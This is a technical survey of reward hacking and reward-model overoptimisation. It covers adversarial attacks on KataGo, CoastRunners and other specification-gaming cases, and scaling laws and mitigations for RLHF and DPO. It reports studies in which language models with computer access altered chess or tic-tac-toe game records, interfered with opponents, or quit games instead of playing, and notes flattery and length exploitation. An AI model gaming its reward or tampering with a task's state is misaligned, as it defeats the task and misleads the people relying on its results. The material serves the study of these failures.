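In one real example, the program that beats KataGo earned its reward within the rules but learned very little Go that is useful against anyone else. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program trained to exploit weak play. Some of its training opponents have deliberate flaws, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously, and never adapt. Others come from a league of strong players or are earlier versions of the program, which should stop it from becoming good only at beating the flawed ones.

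Training can teach a model to exploit human mistakes in both games and RLHF. A model that traps a human opponent still achieves the true objective, because it wins a real game. In RLHF, people are judges instead of opponents, so a model can exploit their mistakes to get high scores for confident but false answers, which fail the true objective.

### The pass attack and Tromp–Taylor scoring

Before the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues found a simpler way to beat KataGo that relies on how a game of Go ends. Their games used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are short, exact and suited to computers. In Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go*, the game ends when both players pass in succession. A player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that connect only to her stones.

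People usually stop earlier, agree which stones are dead (their owner could not save them from capture), and remove these before counting. The two procedures can produce different winners.

Suppose that KataGo, playing White, has 50 stones around a connected area of 251 points. The area contains 10 scattered black stones that cannot survive and 241 empty points. Black, the attacker, has another 40 stones and 20 empty points in a corner. Two people would remove the dead stones and count 301 points for White and 60 for Black. If both sides pass with the dead stones still on the board, the 241 empty points connect to stones of both colours, so neither side gets them. Black then wins with 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 points against White's 56.5, which is 50 for its stones plus 6.5 in compensation for moving second.

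The version of the rules that Wang and colleagues used removes opposing stones from territory that an algorithm can prove would stay safe even if its owner passed every turn. The trick therefore works only if KataGo passes before its territory is provably safe. KataGo had no good reason to pass so early, because it could have captured the dead stones first without losing points. A point in a player's own territory scores the same whether it is empty or holds that player's stone.

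KataGo nevertheless passed too soon in almost every game when it played without search, and it lost 99.9% of its games. At that setting, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched so that it cannot pass while passing could still change the result.

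Passing was a blunder under the rules of the match, even if KataGo played well by human standards and lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues defend judging KataGo by these rules because it had trained on them at least as often as on any other set, its network receives the rules as an input, and they had switched off its options for human-style play. On this view, the pass attack is another failure of the player rather than a flaw in the reward.

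It is less clear whether the attacker exploited its own reward. It received +1 for positions that any club player would score as a crushing defeat for it. Wang and colleagues wanted wins under Tromp–Taylor rules, so the reward was correct for their purpose. If they had wanted a program that wins at Go as people play it, the attacker would have hacked its reward even though the reward was calculated correctly. An exact rule can protect against reward hacking only if it is the rule the designers care about.

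Removing dead stones before scoring would fix the problem, but someone would have to judge which stones are dead. Tromp and Taylor let the players settle this by agreement after two passes. If they disagree, they can play on and capture the stones that really are dead. Players can therefore resolve a dispute about a Go position by making more moves, which is not possible when judging a poem or a summary.

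### Points in place of the outcome

The score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is a real example of an exact rule that measures the wrong thing, as the reward for captures did in the hypothetical chess program. Clark and Amodei (2016) trained a program on this score and described the result in the OpenAI article *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

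A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. Suppose a boat that finishes the course hits 30 targets before its race ends, while a circling boat hits 3 targets every 10 seconds. After 100 seconds the circling boat has also hit 30, and every further lap adds to its lead. The game computed the score correctly, but it was a mistake to use the score as a substitute for winning the race.

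A reward for the final position in the race would have removed this incentive, but it would have been harder to learn from. An untrained program steers at random and may never reach the finish. Every attempt then earns the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. Developers often use points because a program starts earning them early and receives them frequently. AlphaZero could learn without points because in self-play the opponent is just as bad at the start, and one side can win even when both play at random.

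In other cases, the program that computes the reward contains an error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them. In one project, candidates had to control a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable, and the simulator scored them on the forces involved. Some candidates applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number. The simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft.

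A simulator approximates the physical world, and any difference between the two can produce false reward. Like the faults of a reward model, these differences may be harmless until an optimiser searches for them. A chess program can't have this problem in quite the same form, because the rules of chess define what a win is, and the software only has to implement those rules correctly.

### Tasks with an open boundary

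The Tromp–Taylor rules don't cover clocks, disturbances of the board or unfair advice. Bill Taylor, borrowing a phrase from Barry Phease, describes rules on these matters as "not rules of the game, but rules about playing the game". AlphaZero doesn't need them because its software only lets it choose a legal move.

In another example from Lehman and colleagues, students wrote programs to play a form of tic-tac-toe against each other on an unlimited board. One evolved program learned to place marks extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to enlarge their stored copy of the board and crashed, which counted as a loss under the competition's rules. The distant moves were legal, but the program won by making the other players' software fail.

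Developers often let language models read files and run commands, so the models can do much more than choose from a list of legal moves. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models access to a computer and told them to win against a strong chess engine. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some models altered the state of the game instead of outplaying the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to interfere with the game without prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

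*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behaviour in ordinary tic-tac-toe against a program built to play perfectly, so that no legal strategy can win. Models most often changed the record of the position, and less often interfered with the opponent or the program that applied the rules. When told not to lose, they frequently left the game instead of making moves that might lose it. Leaving follows from an instruction that rewards the absence of a loss, and would occur even if the models could not tamper with the game.

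These experiments tested finished models without training them on the result of the game. They show that a model may look for a way around the rules, but they don't measure how much training would reinforce this behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some evidence about training. It introduces eight kinds of task, five of them unrelated to programming, in which a model can score highly through actions that the designers did not intend. All the models tested did this at appreciable rates in most settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, and countermeasures applied after training reduced but did not eliminate the behaviour.

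A Go program can have complete knowledge of the scoring rule and use it only to choose better moves, whereas an agent that can act outside its task might use the same knowledge to get a score without doing the work.

### The missing property in each case

KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because its training included too few games with rings and no opponent that punished the mistake, so these defeats are not evidence that its reward was exploitable. In most of the other cases, the reward lacked something that a game of Go or chess between programs normally has.

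| Case | What failed | Missing property |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic and gift attacks on KataGo | The player | An opponent that punishes the mistake, and enough games from such positions |
| Training against beginners | The choice of opponents, if the aim was perfect play | An opponent of equal strength |
| Pass attack | The player under Tromp–Taylor rules, or the rule if the aim was Go as people score it | For the player, an opponent that punishes early passes; for the rule, a result that is the true objective |
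| CoastRunners | The choice of reward | A result that is the true objective |
| Aircraft simulator | The rule | A result computed without error |
| Tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board | The boundary | No way to affect the result from outside the game |
| Language models told to win at chess or tic-tac-toe | The boundary | Legal moves as the only way to affect the result |

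## How optimisation exploits a learned reward model

The score in the game CoastRunners was calculated without error but still rewarded the wrong behaviour. A reward model can also reward the wrong behaviour, and it makes scoring errors because developers fit it to a limited sample of people's choices. These faults matter when training finds a policy that scores higher by doing the task worse.

### Hackable rewards

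Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of this danger. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*.

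In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but a lower true reward (1 against 2), so the rewards are hackable. If the robot always cleans the same rooms, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it leaves out only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either of the other two.

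The second proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so its proxy reward is higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy fails in this way. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is *trivial* (every policy gets the same average reward) or the two are *equivalent* (they rank all policies in the same order). The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with every small change to its probabilities, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

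For finite sets of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist, as with the robot that always cleans the same rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds an exception that Skalse and colleagues missed. If a set has only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with that ranking or reverse it. A language model, however, assigns a probability to every response, and training adjusts these probabilities by small amounts rather than choosing from a short list of policies.

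The theorem also applies to rewards computed by a rule. The outcome of a Go game is unhackable when the objective is to win, because the reward and the objective are then the same. A small difference between them is enough to make the reward hackable. Suppose a developer trains a chess program on 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but enters it in a tournament that gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw. A program that draws every game has an average reward of 0 and earns 1 point per game. One that wins 45% of its games and loses the rest has a lower average reward, −0.1, but earns 1.35 points per game. Both scoring systems rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but a draw is halfway between a loss and a win in training and only a third of the way in the tournament.

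A reward model would therefore have to correctly rank every pair of responses that the policy could write, and the differences between its scores would also need the right relative sizes. No realistic number of human comparisons can guarantee that.

Practically every reward model is hackable, but it is exploitable only if training can reach a policy that does worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts a tiny reversal as much as a disastrous one and includes reversals that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same objection and proposes a different definition. In earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

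### Selection for error

This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original remark was about monetary economics, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits later writers with the general version. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

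The *regressional* form occurs whenever a proxy contains random error. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it. The highest-scoring responses are usually both good and overrated, so selecting them selects partly for error.

Suppose that the true quality of a policy's responses has a variance of 1, and that the proxy score equals the true quality plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. If both follow a normal distribution and the average error is zero, then

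expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Both gains are measured from the average response. A response that scores 3 above the average has an expected true gain of 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, and the other 0.6 is the expected error.

At a score of 6, the expected error is 1.2 and the expected true gain is 4.8, so a developer who trusted the score would probably gain less than expected but would still be right to choose the response. As the score rises, the gap between score and quality grows, but expected quality also rises, so this form alone can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved.

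The effect of selecting for high scores depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in true quality, selection can become harmful, and among the top scores a higher score can go with lower quality.

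Karpathy's example of a repeated "the" shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy usually writes responses with the quality and errors described above, but one response in 1,000 is a meaningless string with a true quality of −3 and a proxy score of 8. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, then gives these results:

| Responses drawn | Chance of drawing a meaningless string | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
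|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.4 | −0.8 |

Only about one in 500 random pairs of responses contains such a string, so a developer who tested the reward model on random pairs would hardly notice the fault. Best-of-n has to draw the string by chance each time, whereas reinforcement learning makes the string more likely every time the policy produces it.

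### Responses unlike the training data

In the *extremal* form, optimisation leads to cases where the relationship between the proxy and the objective no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A reward model interpolates when it scores responses similar to those that annotators compared. It extrapolates when it scores quite different responses, and its errors on these may be large and all in the same direction.

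Answer length is a simple example. Suppose the true quality of an answer of L hundred words is 4L − L², which is highest at 200 words. Annotators compare only answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model learns the straight line 2L + 1 from their choices.

| Length | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.75 | 2 |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 150 words | 3.75 | 4 |
| 200 words | 4 | 5 |
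| 400 words | 0 | 9 |

Within the range of the data, the line is never wrong by more than 0.25. At first, optimisation correctly lengthens the answers. Beyond 200 words, the score keeps rising but the quality falls. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI's optimised models had this problem in practice, writing very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this case *model insufficiency*, because the proxy is too simple to be accurate outside the region where it was fitted. In their other extremal case, the world changes at some boundary. For instance, a relationship between height and wind speed may be correct near the ground and fail above a certain layer of the atmosphere. A larger reward model might learn the curve instead of the line in the first case, but in the second it would still need examples from beyond the boundary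 to learn that anything changes there.

### Padding and flattery

Length can also mislead a reward model when every answer is of ordinary length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length is a clue to quality even if annotators don't care about length itself. Gao and colleagues use this example for the *causal* form of Goodhart's law. If a policy has already written two answers, the longer one will often be more informative. But training can also teach the policy to pad its answers, which makes them longer without making them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a teacher who raises test scores by changing the grades.

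Flattery needs no error in the reward model at all. Suppose that, when two answers are equally good, annotators choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score agreement about 0.4 higher, since sigmoid(0.4) = 0.60. With the KL penalty described earlier, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty follows

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β),

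where r is the score and β the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.4 multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e⁴, or about 55. A policy that agreed with the user half the time now agrees 98% of the time. The annotators had only a slight preference for agreement, and optimisation has turned it into a nearly constant habit. A better network wouldn't help here, because the fault is in the annotators' choices.

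In the *adversarial* form, an agent with its own goals acts on its knowledge of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a possibly untrue story about a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be an example of this form. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that could. In the other three forms, ordinary training is enough to find the reward model's errors, even if the policy has no plan to deceive anyone.

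These categories overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. For reward models, the most useful distinction is between errors that only make the score too optimistic and errors that make further optimisation harmful.

### The scaling laws of 2022

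To find out when optimisation becomes harmful, a developer has to measure the true objective throughout training, which would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI system trained on human feedback. They treated this model's scores as the true objective and called it the "gold" reward model.

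The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted both sets of scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

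The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b differ for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various forms on their data rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

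Each formula gives the point at which optimisation should stop. For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2bd, which is zero at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

The gold score returns to its starting level at twice this distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, which is zero at

d = e^(a/b − 1), where R = b d.

Here the gold score returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

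For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5 (invented values), the peak for reinforcement learning is at d = e, or about 2.72.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The curve is almost flat near its peak, so a developer who stopped somewhat early, at 4 nats, would still get 96% of the possible gain. Continuing to 100 nats would produce a policy much worse than the initial one.

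Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to forms of Goodhart's law. They attribute the coefficient a being smaller than the proxy's slope to regressional error, which reduces the gain from the beginning. They think b, which turns the curve downwards, comes mostly from extremal failures. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

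### Effects of size and data

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size of reward model, while b decreased smoothly as the reward model grew. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats and rises from 1.36 to 1.79. The improvement was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of parameters, and overoptimisation did not disappear at any size.

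More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training it on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on test comparisons are equally robust, whether their accuracy comes from size or data.

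Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one was better at finding errors in its reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was large by current standards.

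The two optimisation methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in the proxy score than best-of-n for the same gain in the gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

The main limitation of these experiments is that a gold model replaces human judges. Its scores are correct by definition, so the experiments measure only how well a proxy copies the gold model's labels. If the gold model gives high scores to flattery or padding, a policy that learns them will appear to improve. In real training, annotators' choices also differ from the true objective, so quality may fall sooner than the curves suggest. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may make some of the same mistakes, which would hide part of the problem.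 Most of the results come from a single set of prompts, although Gao and colleagues saw similar curves with WebGPT.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best-known method of this kind, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and rearranges it to give the score:

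r = β log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the usual reward-model loss and train the policy directly. The policy is then no longer optimised against a frozen network with errors it could exploit, so one might hope that overoptimisation would disappear.

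Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the models' win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

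When the KL penalty was weak, models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. They were still on their first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples can't be the cause. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. One likely reason is that IPO aims for a fixed difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as that difference grows.

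Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to their results. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular formula.

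The cause is partly different from that in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start, and the data contains only one comparison, in which an annotator preferred A to B. One policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.009 and 0.091. Another gives them 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.9899. Both policies make A 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same loss, but the second almost always gives C, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with one comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

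These models also exploited response length, and the smaller the model, the more closely its implied scores followed length. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length during training, overoptimisation remained and may even have worsened, so length was only one of several features the models exploited. They also found that how accurately a policy's implied scores ranked test comparisons was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries, so a developer can't rely on that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

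Later work on direct methods reports the same problem in varying degrees. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that performance commonly rises and then falls with these methods. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports a relatively modest decline for its own variant. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found measures that reliably indicate when performance is starting to decline.

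### Measurements with newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and mostly larger models. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, have 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user conversations, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For testing, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and applied best-of-n selection, up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

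They studied how the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain from optimisation, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of its variation when the labels had no noise. √(log M) increases by only 40% when the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, and another 40% increase would take about 60 billion comparisons.

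A simple model explains why the growth is so slow. Suppose that the true qualities of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and they reveal nothing about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the average advantage of the best response among those compared, which grows very slowly with their number. A limit of K nats on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. Together, the two limits give

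gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second quantity, further optimisation has nothing more to gain from the data, however well the developers train the reward model. The formula sets a ceiling on the gain and does not predict a fall.

The evidence for the exact form is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The gold-score distributions that Aouad and colleagues examined also departed from the normal distribution the theory assumes. Even when random variation reversed about a third of the labels, the peak still grew in roughly the same way.

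These results support part of the earlier account, namely that a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons can support only limited improvement and that more data raises the limit slowly. But the fits describe the height of the peak, not the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged policy, leaving policy training and human preferences to future work. Their proxies and policy are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

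*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that overoptimisation persists in RLHF, in direct methods and in selection among samples. It relies partly on the 2022 scaling laws and on later results for direct methods, so it adds little independent evidence about how far the largest current models can be optimised before quality falls. The 2022 coefficients can't establish that limit either, because they depend on the reward model, its data and the optimisation method.

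## Attempts to make learned rewards harder to exploit

Developers can limit overoptimisation by keeping the policy close to its starting point or by making the reward stay accurate for longer. Several of these methods copy a feature of game outcomes, such as fixed rules, a steady supply of new labels, or an opponent that exploits mistakes.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy close to its starting point. The reward model should be most reliable there, because annotators mostly compared responses similar to those the starting policy produces.

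Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence a policy had reached. A penalty that holds the policy where the gold score peaks would give the same gold score as stopping an unpenalized run at that point. The penalty therefore acts like early stopping, and the developer still has to find the right strength. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

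A penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error, and proves that whether the penalty fails depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose the reward model's error is so heavy-tailed that the starting policy scores above x with probability 1/x², and so above 1,000 once in a million responses. If training raises the share of these responses to 1%, they contribute at least 10 to the average score, and the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. If training instead raises the share of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, those responses also contribute at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The average quality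 hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. However strong the KL penalty is, some policy of this kind gets a very high average reward with almost no KL divergence.

If the tail is light instead, with scores above x having probability e^−x, either change requires about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works well in such cases if the error is also independent of quality. Under these conditions, if quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

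Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found nothing extreme. A policy that used the best string in 1% of its responses would move more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

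These tests make the worst case look unlikely for the two models. But Kwa and colleagues think errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so their favourable theorem may not apply either. The worst case also requires training to find extremely rare responses, and the proof shows only that policies favouring such responses exist.

Bounding a learned reward prevents a rare response from greatly raising a policy's average reward. A response that the policy gives 1% of the time can add at most 1% of the reward's range to that average. Game results are also bounded, but a bounded reward model can still give its highest score to a bad answer.

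AlphaZero needs no KL penalty. It starts with random weights, so a penalty for moving away from random play would only slow its learning. Self-play also supplies new labels, in the form of game outcomes, for whatever positions the policy reaches.

### New human labels during training

Developers can copy this part of self-play by collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, training a new reward model on them, and then continuing to train the policy. Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to predict the benefit. In a single round of reinforcement learning, the gold score is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If the developers divide the same distance into k rounds, each round covers d/k and raises the gold score by

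(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total after k rounds is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The gain over a single round is therefore b d log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a single round of distance d = 7.39 ends with a gold score of 0. Four rounds covering the same total distance end with a score of 5.1, compared with the single-round peak of 1.36. The best distance and the highest gold score both grow in proportion to k, so according to this formula, enough new labels would allow unlimited improvement.

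The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round. It also can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the scaling law fails at very short distances. New labels don't affect the errors that *a* reflects, such as selecting responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds. In each round, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human annotators, chose between the responses in each pair, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices.

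The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats, whereas after four rounds it stayed positive. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results, but this takes more compute as the data grows.

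The most reliable version also restarted the policy from its original weights in every round, so the distances did not add up as the formula assumes. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, the policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered. A better reward model may not repair a policy that has already overoptimised and now varies its responses too little to find better ones.

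Self-play can correct a policy much more often than human labeling can, because its exact results need only computing time, while people need time and money to compare even 1,000 pairs of responses. More importantly, new human labels repeat the annotators' mistakes. If annotators slightly prefer flattery, each round trains the reward model to prefer it too. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this problem because their simulated annotator was correct by definition.

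### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If several reward models make different mistakes, a developer can use their disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores from such an ensemble. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the mean:

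reward = mean − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose four of five reward models give a bad response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a better response 1.8. The bad response ranks higher if the scores are averaged, 2 to 1.8, but lower if only the lowest score counts, 1 to 1.8. It also ranks lower with the uncertainty penalty, because its scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its reward to 0 when λ = 0.5.

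Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they reversed a quarter of the labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest of the five scores or penalising uncertainty prevented any visible overoptimisation and gave a final gold score about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

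Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Both conservative methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to do this, which considerably reduced the final gold score. The ensemble therefore let the policy change more before its quality fell. The labels were again simulated, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters.

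Results with real human comparisons were less favourable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size by pretraining five language models with different random seeds and turning each into five reward models. On ordinary test comparisons, models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

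An ensemble benefits from this variety. For summaries of Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare the best of 64 responses with responses from the starting policy:

| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

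In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining were also the least likely to decline in quality. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on this data showed more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five hacks that every member of an ensemble rewarded. About 8% of responses in the chatbot data contained lists, but about half of the policy's responses did after training with an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

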